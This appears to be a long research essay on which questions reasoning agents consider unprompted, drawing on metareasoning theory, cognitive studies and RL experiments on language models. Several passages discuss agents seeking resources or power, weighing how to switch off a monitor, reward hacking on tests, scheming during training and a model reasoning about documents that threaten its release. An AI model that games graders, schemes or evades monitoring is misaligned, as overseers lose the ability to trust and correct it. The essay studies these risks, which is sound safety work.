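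A thought is also easier to abandon than an action. If the agent decides against applying, it has lost a little time and the firm is unaffected. An application uses up somebody's patience, and the agent may not be able to recover the money it spends. Some ways of getting resources, such as taking over another machine, do harm even if the agent later gives them up. Seeking power can also be a slower route to the goal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can move to a position that gives it three possible destinations, or go more directly to two of them. The first position gives it more power, but when rewards are drawn evenly, moving there is the better choice only a third of the time. An agent that considers that move will usually decide against it.

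For this reason, an overseer who finds such a thought in an agent's notes learns little about what the agent intends. Suppose that one agent in a hundred wants computing power for its own sake and always thinks about how to get more, and that 80% of ordinary agents also think about it because it would help with their work. Seeing the thought should raise the overseer's estimate of the chance that she has the unusual agent from 1% to only about 1.2%. If only 5% of ordinary agents thought about it, her estimate should rise to about 17%. An agent therefore reveals less by asking a question that is useful for many goals. An overseer learns much more from an agent that applies for computing time after concluding that the time won't help its routes.

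A thought about resources or overseers is still some evidence of what an agent might do, because an ideal planner only considers a question if some answer would change its actions. If it considers how to get more computing time, it might try to get more. If it considers how to switch off the system that monitors it, it might try to do so, but it might also want to warn its overseer about a weakness or avoid disabling the monitor by accident. The overseer can learn more from what the agent does with the answer, or from a detailed plan that has only one sensible use, than from the topic alone.

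### When these questions are not worth asking

A goal can be so narrow or urgent that thinking about resources is a waste of time. Gallow imagines that Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Acquiring better technology or more money would delay the milk. Sia might still think about time, such as which checkout line is shortest, but it would have no use for most of Bostrom's list. An agent that has to answer in a single message is in a similar position, because it can't use money it would get next week, and whether it will still be running tomorrow doesn't affect its answer.

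Small stakes have the same effect, because thinking takes as much effort for a small job as for a large one. If everything in the delivery example were a tenth of the size except the effort of thinking, the agent would lose 1 by applying and gain 3 if the extra time helped. Thinking would still take away 1, as much as applying, so thinking first would never be the best course. The agent would do better to apply at once if the chance that the extra time would help was above one in three, and to forget the idea if it was below.

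The hardest limit to assess is what the agent's goal is. Suppose developers reward a model whenever it solves a mathematics problem, and during training it can't get more computers, so all it can do is think. It might come to have the goal of solving problems by any available means, or the goal of solving them by thinking. Both would earn the same rewards in training. But if the model later works somewhere with other computers within reach, only the first goal gives it a reason to wonder how to use them. With the second, it would have as little use for them as someone doing a crossword for fun has for the printed solution, though it could still ask how to divide its limited thinking among its problems. We can't use the theorems to predict which of these goals the model will have, because they assume an agent that already has one.

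## Can a real reasoner tell which questions are worth thinking about?

The agents in these examples knew in advance what each question was worth. The report-writing agent knew, before thinking about its reviewer, that working out her taste would add 21 to its expected payment and that polishing would add 5. A real agent would have to estimate how likely she is to prefer brevity, how she would react to each format, and how well it could guess her taste, and making those estimates takes thought. If that thought used up more than the 18 the agent stood to gain, it would have done better to write the long report straight away.

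### Why nobody can build the ideal planner

An ideal planner has to find the best sequence of computations. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin (2015) examines how hard that is, using the example of a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. Longer planning leads to a better decision, but it uses power and leaves less time before the storm arrives. At each step, the rover must either improve its plan or act on the one it has. Lin proves that the time needed to make this choice perfectly is at most some fixed power of the time the planning itself takes.

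That doesn't help the rover much, because it would still take noticeably longer to decide whether to plan than to make the plan. It would then have to decide how to divide its time between planning and deciding whether to plan, which is another problem of the same kind, and so on without end. The method in Lin's proof also starts by running the planning program until it finishes, so the rover would have a complete plan before it knew whether planning was worthwhile.

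Choosing what to think about is hard even when each thought is simple. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, imagine a robot that can dig at one of three sites or stay at home, which is worth 1. One site has a one in eight chance of holding gold, worth 5. The other two have even chances of holding silver, worth 3, and copper, worth 2, respectively. The robot has five hours for tests, but the silver test takes three hours and the others take two each, so it can't do them all. Its best plan is to test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, because copper is worth less than silver and finding it wouldn't affect where to dig. If it doesn't find silver, it should test for copper. The best next test therefore depends on the last result, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly as sites are added. Conitzer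 and Sandholm prove that choosing the best first test is NP-hard, even if each site needs at most one test and each result can only be worth −1, 0 or 1. No known method for solving an NP-hard problem is both always right and fast on every large case.

These results are about finding the best possible sequence of thoughts, but an agent can often do well with a rough choice. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, an agent that is already good at reasoning will often do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it reaches the same decision after much more work. Some metareasoning can be better than either. Similarly, many quick, slightly wrong adjustments usually train a neural network better than a few exact ones. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) studies how to divide resources between thinking and deciding what to think about,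 and finds that it is sometimes best to devote little or nothing to the deciding.

### An agent that looks one thought ahead

Treating metareasoning as a decision problem helps show what a rough choice leaves out. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) describes the standard way to do this, which uses a Markov decision process, the same kind of model Turner and colleagues used. Here the states are the agent's possible beliefs and the actions are computations. Each computation changes the agent's beliefs and carries a penalty. The agent can also stop thinking, and it then receives whatever its best option is worth according to its current beliefs.

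Suppose the manager choosing a supplier has two plans. Plan A renews an old contract and is sure to save 50. Plan B uses a new supplier and saves 100, but only if the supplier has an export license and its parts fit the firm's machines. Otherwise it saves nothing. She thinks each condition has a 50% chance of holding, independently of the other, so Plan B saves 25 on average. Checking each condition costs 2.

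There are nine states of belief in this problem, since each condition can be confirmed, ruled out or unknown. We can work out what each is worth by starting from the states in which she knows everything and working backwards:

| What she knows | Sign now | Check once more, then sign | Check once more, then do whatever is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 48 | 59.5 |
| One condition holds | 50 | 73 | 73 |
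| One condition fails | 50 | 48 | 48 |

If she has confirmed the license, checking the fit gives her an expected saving of 73, which is the average of 100 and 50, less the 2 she spends on the check. At the start, checking the license gives her an expected saving of 59.5, which is the average of 73 and Plan A's 50, less another 2. Thinking it through therefore adds 9.5 to what Plan A would save. The gain is 12.5 before subtracting what she spends on the checks, because a quarter of the time she finds that both conditions hold and saves 100 instead of 50. She spends 3 on average, because half the time the license check rules out the alternative and she doesn't need to check the fit.

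A short-sighted thinker values each computation as if it were the last. Hay and colleagues showed that a thinker who follows this one-step rule never thinks too long but may stop too early. In this case, she would stop before checking anything. If the license is in order, Plan B is worth 50, the same as Plan A. If it isn't, Plan B is worth nothing. Either way, she does no better than by signing for Plan A at once, so checking the license by itself is worth 0, or −2 after its cost. The same is true of checking the fit.

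Whether the short-sighted thinker makes this mistake depends on how much Plan A saves. If Plan A saved only 40, a license would make Plan B the better choice, and the short-sighted thinker would check for one. With these costs, it starts checking only if Plan A saves less than 46, while the ideal planner starts if Plan A saves less than 88. Looking two thoughts ahead would solve this problem, but not a slightly longer one. Suppose Plan B also needed the supplier's bank to approve a loan, which has a 50% chance of happening. Even after two good answers, Plan B would be worth only 50, so a thinker who looked two steps ahead would see no gain in starting. Yet making the three checks in order, and stopping at the first bad answer, would add 2.75 on average after costs.

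Thinking about how to gain resources often has this structure, because several things have to go right before a resource is useful. The agent that planned delivery routes could settle with one thought whether extra computing time would help. Suppose instead that the extra time helps only if the routes can still be improved and the firm grants the time before the vans leave, and that the agent gives each condition a one in three chance. If it learns that one condition holds, the expected benefit of applying is a third of 30, which only offsets the 10 it loses by applying. An agent that looks only one thought ahead would therefore drop the subject. If each thought reduces the payoff by 0.5, an agent that considers the whole sequence would expect to gain about 1.6.

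The question of the reviewer's taste is different, because one look at her old comments could show the agent which format to use, and knowing that was worth 21 immediately. A short-sighted agent would consider this question as readily as the ideal planner would. So we should expect such agents to think about what their overseers like more reliably than they think about many-step ways to get money or computing power, even where both would be worth thinking about.

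A short-sighted agent may still follow a line of thought that takes several steps if someone else takes the first one. If a colleague mentions that the new supplier has its license, checking the fit is immediately worth 25 − 2 = 23, so the manager will do it. The agent might also treat several thoughts as one. If the manager treats both checks as a single job, "looking into Plan B", it is worth 12.5 − 4 = 8.5, and she takes it on. Hay and colleagues proposed a similar "blinkered" rule, which values a computation by assuming that any further thinking will be about the same option. An agent using this rule would start on Plan B, because both checks are about that plan.

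The one-step rule works best when each thought helps less than the one before. Conitzer and Sandholm say that dividing time among several problems is also fairly easy in that case, but that many methods have a set-up period in which nothing improves. They imagine a newspaper company that has until early morning to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, its best plan is to spend three on one city and two on another, which saves 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the remaining city and save 4, so an extra hour can change the best use of the other five.

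### Rules that learn the value of a thought

An agent could avoid working out the value of each computation by learning to estimate it. Callaway and colleagues built a program that does this, based on the fact that the true value before costs usually lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The lower one is the gain if the agent has to decide straight after this computation, and the upper one is the gain from learning everything. Their estimate is a weighted mixture:

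$$\widehat{\mathrm{VOC}}=w_1\,\mathrm{VOI}_1+w_2\,\mathrm{VPI}+w_3\,\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}}-w_4\,\mathrm{cost}$$

Here $\mathrm{VOI}_1$ is the gain from deciding straight after the computation, $\mathrm{VPI}$ is the gain from perfect information, and $\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}}$ is the gain from perfect information about only the facts relevant to what the computation is about. The program finds the weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ by trying different values and keeping the ones that earn the most. The manager's license check has a $\mathrm{VOI}_1$ of 0 and a $\mathrm{VPI}$ of 12.5. A rule that gave each a weight of one half and subtracted the cost once would score the check at 6.25 − 2 = 4.25, so she would make it. If the license turned out to be missing, both quantities would fall to 0 and she would stop.

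Callaway and colleagues compared the learned rule with others on several tasks. In one, the agent chose among two to five options and could simulate each of them repeatedly before choosing. In another, it planned a route down a branching tree and could pay to see the reward at any point. The scores are average rewards after subtracting the cost of thinking, and for the trees they are per step of the route:

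| Rule | Choosing an option | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rule | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered rule | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always think for as long as allowed | 0.20 | −1.74 |

The best possible score for choosing an option was 0.660. For the trees, Callaway and colleagues could calculate the best possible rule only for the two smallest sizes, because larger ones would have taken well over six hours. The learned rule got 98.4% of the best rule's score on those two sizes. A standard deep reinforcement learning program that they trained to choose an option scored 0.58, slightly worse than the one-step rule, although it had at least five times as much practice as the learned rule. So practice alone was not enough to beat the short-sighted one-step rule, at least for that program. The learned rule succeeded because its designers gave it the right quantities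 to combine.

In the simplest task, the agent gathered evidence before predicting one of two outcomes. When the penalty for gathering each piece of evidence was very small, the true value of a piece depended mostly on what perfect information would be worth. When the penalty was a hundred times larger, the immediate gain from that piece alone accounted for its value completely. An agent that can think with little penalty therefore loses more by looking only one step ahead, and has more reason to follow long lines of thought.

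In a simulation of the tornado problem, the learned rule's choices also made up for the time it spent making them. It had 24 hours to choose which storm simulations to run for 10 or 30 cities, with a penalty of 1 for an unnecessary evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a stricken city. It took a few thousandths of a second to choose each simulation, and it made better evacuation decisions than a rule that divided the simulations evenly among the cities. This worked because simulating a storm takes far longer than choosing which one to simulate. The rule also had an exact model of how each simulation could change its beliefs, which an agent thinking about an open-ended job does not have.

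### What people think about when nobody asks

People choose among an enormous number of possible thoughts without any such model. According to Klinger (2013), in *Goal Commitments and the content of thoughts and dreams*, between about a third and a half of waking thoughts are unrelated to the current task. He argues that the subjects of these thoughts come mostly from the person's goals. Once someone commits to a goal, it becomes what he calls a current concern until they reach it or give it up, and they become quicker to notice anything connected with it. The examples of goals in *Dispatching the wandering mind?* range from doing the laundry that evening to finishing a degree.

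In the experiment that best supports this, Klinger's group used interviews and questionnaires to identify each participant's goals. A few days later, the participant listened to two 15-minute stories at once, one in each ear, and used a switch to show which one they were following. At certain points, the experimenters had changed a few words in one story to relate to one of the participant's goals, and a few words in the other to relate to someone else's. Ten seconds after each pair of passages, the tape stopped and the participant reported what they were thinking. In each session, on average, participants' thoughts related to 3.73 of the passages about their own goals and 1.95 of the others. They also recalled about twice as many of the passages about their own goals. The effect disappeared when participants heard tapes made for other people, so it didn't come from the passages themselves.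 In a small sleep study of seven participants, phrases about their own goals appeared in 34% of dream reports and phrases about other people's goals in 11%.

Larger studies of spontaneous thought suggest the same thing. Mildner and Tamir (2024), in *Why do we think?*, used language-processing software to analyze thoughts that 3,359 people spoke aloud, and concluded that spontaneous thinking keeps people focused on their current concerns and helps them organize their memories. *Spontaneous Goal-Related Cognition Predicts Well-Being and Real-World Goal Attainment Across Adulthood* reports two studies, with 173 people in total, in which participants thought about their goals without being told to. Those who contrasted a future they hoped for with the obstacles in its way tended to feel better and achieve more of their goals, although the studies can't show whether the thinking caused the success.

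As the theory of valuable computations would predict, people take up questions nobody has asked them, the questions tend to bear on their goals, and Klinger reports that their minds wander less when more is at stake in the task at hand. But in his experiments, a few words on a tape were enough to set off a thought, whether or not the participant could learn anything from it. He also describes how people anxious about a job or a relationship keep thinking about it because each thought reminds them of another. They may go on long after they have learned all they can from past events, when an ideal planner would have stopped, and feel worse for it.

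The options people consider also reflect what has worked for them before. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. People had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, then listed every dish that had come to mind. They rated 66% of these dishes above average in general and 13% below average. When they rated how well the same dishes suited someone recovering from dental surgery, 49% were above average and 33% below. So dishes came to mind mostly because people generally liked them, and people then used the restrictions to choose among them.

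Letting habit suggest a few options and judging only those is a sensible way to save time, though it occasionally misses the best option. Morris and colleagues simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time, in which judging an action took one unit and performing it took 25. An agent that judged every action could perform only one, while an agent that acted on habit alone could perform 41. When habit was an imperfect guide, the best approach was to let it suggest two to twelve actions and judge only those. The same method would be a reasonable way to choose questions, but a question that has never been useful before may not come to mind, however useful it would be now.

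People can still learn to think ahead when the situation rewards it. In three of four experiments published together in 2022, Frederick Callaway and a group of psychologists gave people a board on which a cartoon spider could move along paths, gaining or losing points at each place. The points at each place were hidden until the player clicked on it, and each click took three seconds, so the clicks stood in for steps of thought. In the first experiment, the board had 17 places, but a player's knowledge of it could be in any of more than four billion states. Players earned 4.94 points a round more than they would have by clicking at random, and only 0.92 less than the best possible player would have with the same number of clicks. A model that looked one step ahead earned less than the players did and predicted their clicks poorly.

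When the largest gains and losses were at the ends of the paths, and players could click anywhere, most of them looked at the ends first, the opposite of what a short-sighted thinker would do. Callaway's group suggests that people were more far-sighted than usual because they got plenty of practice and immediate feedback, which are both rare in life. Where the order made no difference, players tended to keep the habit of exploring paths from the beginning, as they would have to on most real journeys.

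### How a thought gets its turn

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to make brain-like AI safe, has a model of how brains could choose their thoughts without calculating what each one is worth. In his account, one system, mostly in the cortex, produces a thought, which may be a memory, a plan or an idle question. Other circuits have learned to predict what usually follows from such thoughts, like a sweet taste or embarrassment. A largely innate system then uses these predictions, along with signals such as hunger and pain, to judge the thought good or bad. If the thought is judged good, it persists and can lead to action or further thoughts. Otherwise the brain drops it and produces another. Byrnes gives the example of a fish swimming home that reaches a fork and thinks of turning towards a reef where it often finds food. If that thought seems better than going home, the fish turns; otherwise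 the thought of home returns and it swims on.

Byrnes presents this as his own view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists. If it is roughly right, it shows how a brain could escape the endless regress in Lin's analysis, since a learned guess about a thought takes almost no thinking. The guess can also reflect rewards that come much later. A manager who has often gained by investigating new suppliers may feel drawn to check the license, even though that check is worth nothing by itself. A manager without that experience may drop the idea.

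The same mechanism can make mistakes that the ideal planner cannot. Byrnes notes that in the brain, unlike in the usual textbook models of reinforcement learning, rewards depend partly on what the animal is thinking. An animal could therefore neglect a question because it feels unpleasant, even when the answer would be useful, and keep returning to a pleasant one after there is nothing more to learn from it.

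Two agents with the same goal and the same information may think about different questions. An agent that has often had work rejected by fussy reviewers will probably think about the reviewer before it starts writing, and may do so even when a program is doing the checking. It is less likely to wonder how to get more computing time, unless thinking about that has helped before or something it comes across supplies the first step, such as a notice about unused machines. If thinking takes little time or computation, it can follow more of these leads to the end. To predict which questions an agent will take up unprompted, we would have to know which of its past thinking was rewarded, and for a language model that means looking at its training.

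## What does training teach a language model to think about?

Reinforcement learning makes a language model more likely to repeat everything it wrote in high-scoring attempts, including its chain of thought, and less likely to repeat what it wrote in low-scoring ones. Suppose a model working on a programming task writes three sentences about algorithms and one about which tests the grader will probably run. If its code passes, the sentence about the grader becomes slightly more likely on similar tasks, along with the three about algorithms.

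A sentence that doesn't affect the result appears about as often in failures as in successes, so training's adjustments to its probability largely cancel out. A sentence that helps appears more often in successes, so it becomes more likely over thousands of attempts, whether it is about algebra or about the person marking the algebra.

### How a useful thought spreads

Suppose one kind of thought, such as a guess about what the tests will check, appears in a share $p$ of a model's attempts. The model succeeds in 60% of the attempts that contain the thought and in 50% of the others, so its overall success rate is

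$$J=0.6\,p+0.5\,(1-p)=0.5+0.1\,p.$$

Training doesn't set $p$ directly. It changes the model's internal numbers, and we can stand in for all of them with a single number $\theta$, where $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If $\theta$ is large, the thought appears in almost every attempt, and if it is far below zero, the thought hardly ever appears. Each round of training moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the success rate, with a push equal to how fast the success rate rises with $\theta$:

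$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=p(1-p)\times 0.1$$

When the thought appears in a tenth of attempts, the push is 0.009. When it appears in one attempt in a thousand, the push is only about 0.0001, although the thought is just as useful. Training can reinforce a thought only through attempts that contain it, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that a thousand attempts won't include the rare thought at all.

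The gap widens during training because each gain in $p$ strengthens the next push. If each round adds the push to $\theta$, then after 1,000 rounds the thought that started at 10% appears in about 99% of attempts, while the one that started at 0.1% appears in only 0.11%. The second thought would need about 10,000 rounds to reach half of all attempts. If the success rate is 50% with or without the thought, the push is zero for every $p$, and if the thought lowers the success rate, the push is negative.

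An ideal planner would take up either thought on the first occasion, because it considers only whether the thought would help now. A trained model takes up a question because considering similar questions helped in training. Its habits are more like the learned guesses that Byrnes describes in brains than a calculation.

The example is much simpler than a real model, in which many habits share the same parameters, so strengthening one can strengthen another that the training tasks never required.

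### What the experiments find

If this account is right, two models that start with different habits should learn different amounts from the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). They gave two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. Both models started out poor at the game, but Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

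Before the training, Qwen checked its results, gave up failing approaches, broke problems into steps and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. When Gandhi and colleagues first showed Llama examples that contained these habits, it matched or beat Qwen after the same training, even when the solutions in the examples were wrong. Examples padded with meaningless filler of the same length didn't help. Gandhi and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories", which is the case of very small $p$ in the example above.

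Whether a habit lasted also depended on which other habits the examples showed. After learning from examples with all four, Llama came to check its work and backtrack more, and to set intermediate steps and work backwards less. When the examples paired either of the two declining habits with backtracking alone, that habit survived. So a way of thinking can disappear in training because another one works better.

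Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a base model of four billion parameters with a version trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On 120 hard competition problems, the base model was right 10.0% of the time and the trained one 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, about nine-tenths of the full gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough alone to produce about a third of the gain.

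The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, and its responses were twice as long. Inserting such words by fixed rules did not produce the same benefit, so training seems to have taught the model when to backtrack as well as to do it more often. Training also narrowed what the model tried. Across 16 responses to the same problem, the base model began in 15.6 different ways on average, and the trained model in 3.2. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems at least once, while the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5%. Reinforcement learning of this kind may therefore make some useful but unusual thoughts rarer.

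Neither experiment looked at unprompted questions. The most direct evidence on those comes from *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend, in this case by writing code that handles a faulty test as a special case instead of solving the problem. The team had GPT-4o-mini write solutions under a prompt that encouraged such hacks, threw away every solution that contained one, and trained the model on the rest with the encouraging prompt removed. Afterwards the model hacked more often than it had before the training.

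The team attributes the hacking to the reasoning before the honest solutions, which still dwelt on the tests. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test, 32% included an intention to pass the tests, and 20% included a remark that one of the tests was wrong. The model had learned to think about the tests, and when it did so on new problems, it sometimes went on to hack.

The data set had only 146 examples, and the models were trained to imitate text rather than rewarded for their scores. The team agreed with a commenter that they should also try training on the answers alone, to show how much of the effect came from the reasoning. The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, possibly because they had less to learn from the reasoning about tests and more to learn from the honest endings. Another commenter pointed out that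 training makes a piece of text more likely through whatever internal change is easiest, which need not strengthen the process that first produced the text.

### Does a model that gets rewards think about rewards?

Training strengthens whatever came before a reward. Alex Turner, who led the work on optimal policies and power described earlier, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that "reward does not automatically spawn thoughts about reward". He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot is dealing with rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens its ways of recognizing and picking up rubbish. It might later learn that the button exists and what it does, but it would have no habit of acting on thoughts about the button, because they have never come before a reward.

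If someone asks why the robot wouldn't begin by thinking "if I put this away, I'll be rewarded", Turner asks in return why a robot in a blue room wouldn't begin by thinking "if I put this away, the wall will be blue". Both thoughts would come before success equally often.

Turner's reply works well for a robot that starts from nothing, because thoughts of blue walls and thoughts of buttons are both extremely rare for it. It works less well for a language model, which has read about exams, reviews, software tests and machine learning before it receives its first reward. Such a model is much more likely to write "the grader will probably check for this" than "the wall will be blue", and the thought about the grader is also more useful. Turner says in the essay that he had not yet analyzed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model.

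He also restricts his claim to methods that adjust an agent's behavior directly, without having it plan with a model of the world, which include the method Gandhi and colleagues used. Gwern disputes how narrow the exceptions are, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* records his view that agents pursue reward under a broad range of algorithms. That dispute is mostly about what an agent ultimately wants. A model can get into the habit of guessing how it will be graded without wanting reward for its own sake, just as a student who loves history can still wonder what will be on the exam.

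### What an idle thought costs

Some thoughts don't improve a model's score in training and take up capacity it could use for the task. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) asks whether training would remove such thoughts from a schemer, an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its distant goal, and it has to keep checking whether it should stop cooperating. An AI that only wants to do well on the task can skip this reasoning.

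Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a schemer's extra reasoning uses. He assumes that a model does fewer than 10,000 sequential processing steps per input, that a schemer needs at least ten of them to decide to cooperate with training, and that it doesn't start the task until it has decided. The extra reasoning then uses about 0.1% of the computation the schemer could have spent on the task. Schemers may also have an advantage, because their goals can be simpler to store. Carlsmith estimates that this saves no more than 0.0001% of the model's parameters, so he thinks the disadvantage of the extra reasoning matters more.

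He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". A model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its work, or settle the matter once and store the conclusion. He also thinks both effects could be negligible compared with factors such as how much room a model has to write or when its developers stop training.

Suppose a language model would succeed 10 percentage points less often if it lost half its thinking, and that smaller losses do proportionate harm. An idle thought that takes up 0.1% of its thinking would then lower its success rate by 0.02 points. For a 10-point difference to stand out from luck, a thought has to appear in about 100 attempts. For a 0.02-point difference, it has to appear in about 25 million, so training that stops well before then will do little to remove such a short idle thought.

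Carlsmith gives another reason to doubt that schemers would do as well, though he puts little weight on it. If two equally clever people stacked bricks for a million years, one for money at the end and the other because he loved it, Carlsmith would bet on the one who loved it. That person would have picked up many tastes and tricks to do with bricks. Similarly, training might favor a model whose habits are all about the task over one that works out each time why the task is worth doing.

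These arguments apply to thoughts that help with something other than the task. Guessing what the grader will accept also uses computation, but if it raises the success rate by even one percentage point, that gain is many times larger than Carlsmith's 0.1%. Thoughts about getting more computing power usually lack this advantage, because a model that can't get more during training gains nothing from them.

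Developers can penalize idle thoughts during training. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* scores a chain of thought by how much it raises the logarithm of the model's probability for the right answer, minus 0.1 for each token. Ten extra tokens therefore improve the score only if they multiply that probability by more than about 2.7. The model writes four chains of thought for each question and is then trained on those that score above the average. After five rounds, two models trained this way wrote 23% and 32% fewer tokens than with an otherwise similar method that rewards only correct answers. They were at least as accurate, and they saved the most tokens on easy questions.

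Later work has the same aim, including the experiment by Kassenaar and colleagues in which a model learned to choose between answering at once and reasoning at length. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) also rewards shorter reasoning, and it tracks how the mix of backtracking, checking, listing possibilities and setting intermediate goals changes as the reasoning gets shorter. These habits are all ways of working on the problem the model was given.

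These methods all train how much a model thinks, but the task still determines what it thinks about. They discourage thinking about questions nobody asked only when it doesn't raise the score. For example, a length penalty won't discourage a passage about the grader if the passage raises the expected score by more than the penalty lowers it.

### Habits that come from human writing

In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025), the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger doubts that training does much to discourage extra thinking in models that reason at length. He gives a 75% chance that if DeepSeek's R1-Zero had begun training with a habit of scheming briefly at the start of each chain of thought, training would not have removed it, even with a mild penalty on length. Yet models of this kind showed no sign of scheming on ordinary training tasks, even though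 they know a great deal about AI training and have plenty of room to plot. He therefore looks for another explanation for the lack of scheming.

Roger thinks a language model learns what to think about mostly in pretraining. It gets its writing habits from people, and people who work hard on a mathematics problem are rarely plotting against whoever set it. Reinforcement learning adds little. A few megabytes of sample reasoning are enough to turn a base model into a reasoning model, whereas the base model's knowledge fills terabytes. He also thinks R1 was probably trying as hard as it could within the first ten of its 10,000 training steps and spent the rest learning which mathematical strategies work, so there was little pressure to make it scheme.

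Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) later gave a similar account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that further training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, we can predict much of what an assistant will do by asking what sort of person it resembles.

Both accounts are more reassuring about models plotting to deceive an examiner than about models wondering what the examiner wants. In the writing that models learn from, students wonder what will be on the exam and employees wonder what the boss really wants. Wondering about an examiner therefore starts out much more common than planning to deceive one, and training can strengthen the habit of wondering.

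The main objection to Roger's essay came from a commenter who co-wrote a 2025 paper on training models not to scheme. Roger had written that reasoning about reward never takes the form of guessing how the reward works and how to exploit it. The commenter said that an experimental OpenAI model did this late in its reinforcement learning, at great length and in many settings. It was trying "to guess what the reward looks like", and it used more of its knowledge about its own situation as training went on. The commenter attributed the absence of scheming in R1 to the fact that developers don't yet often train models on long tasks, so the models have no hidden long-term goals for such reasoning to serve.

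Roger agreed to qualify his sentence, limiting it to regular training environments. He replied that the examples came from tests whose prompts pointed the model towards breaking rules, and that he expected less deception when the deceptive option was less obvious. The commenter answered that some of the tests gave the model no role or goal. In one, it merely came across documents saying a high score would block its release and lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. Roger agreed this was among the strongest evidence for scheming, though he changed his estimate only a little. He thought there was about a 15% chance of scheming in the first AIs that could speed up safety research tenfold, whereas in 2022 he might have guessed 25%.

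Roger and the commenter disagree about whether reasoning about reward is a step towards scheming. But Roger's reply does little to refute the commenter's evidence that reinforcement learning can increase such reasoning.

### Why longer training could matter more

The longer a model reasons, the more likely a rare thought is to appear. If a guess about the grader has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each 1,000 tokens, it appears in one in a thousand responses of 1,000 tokens and about one in ten responses of 100,000 tokens. If the thought is equally useful in both, training reinforces it about 90 times more strongly on the longer task. An agent working for hours therefore considers more stray questions per attempt than a model solving a single equation, and those that increase reward will become common faster.

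A thought about grading also has to be right to be useful, and Roger thinks this limited such thoughts in models like R1. They didn't know how developers would score them, so it was more efficient to learn to do the task well than to reason about the scoring. He expects more trouble if models learn much more about what earns a reward. He worries most about environments that would reward a model for working out what its developers hope to find and then assembling consistent evidence for it.

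Training can also reinforce a habit that helps a little on every task more than one that helps a lot on a few. Suppose training covers 50 kinds of task equally often. A trick that adds 10 points to the success rate on one kind adds 0.2 points on average. Thinking about the grader might add only 2 points on each of the 50 kinds, but training would then reinforce it ten times as strongly if the two thoughts start out equally common. Turner acknowledges in his essay that with a broad mix of tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, every task may reinforce thoughts about reward, while each skill is reinforced only by its own task.

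Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that a model facing a new kind of task has no special habits for it yet, but may know enough to work out what would score well, and that training then strengthens whatever general way of thinking it used to do so. They compare this with how language models learn general patterns of language instead of memorizing each text.

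Mallen and Shlegeris also give reasons to expect less. Developers may use only a handful of scoring methods, so one simple habit for each could be enough. And many current models probably finish training without trying some hacks that would have been rewarded, because those hacks never came up. In *Learning to select computations* and the other work on ideal metareasoning, a useful computation is always among the options, but a trained model first has to come up with it.

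A model's score on a task doesn't show why it thought about its grader, just as its score on mathematics problems doesn't show which goal it learned from solving them. One model might have learned to read the tests carefully as part of good programming, and another to look for whatever will raise its score. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen explains that such models can behave alike in training but very differently in use, where only the second is likely to look for new ways to get a high score.

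### Could a model start asking about its own goals?

In the cases so far, a thought spread because training rewarded thoughts like it. Seth Herd, who writes about the alignment of agents built on language models, argues that a general skill could also lead a model to a question that no one rewarded. Developers train agents to split a long job into parts and remember what each part is for. An agent might finish sorting product reviews, ask itself why it was sorting them, and recall that the user wanted to know whether the product is good. A model that does this well will score better on long jobs. But the agent can use the same skill to ask why it is doing what the user wants.

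Herd thinks an agent would have some reason to ask what its goals are. An agent that misunderstands a goal is likely to fail at it, and a model's most basic goals exist only as tendencies in its internal numbers, which neither the model nor its developers can read precisely. He lists several conclusions the agent might reach, including that its purpose is just what its developers intended, or that it can set its own goals without any human. He doesn't claim to know which is most likely.

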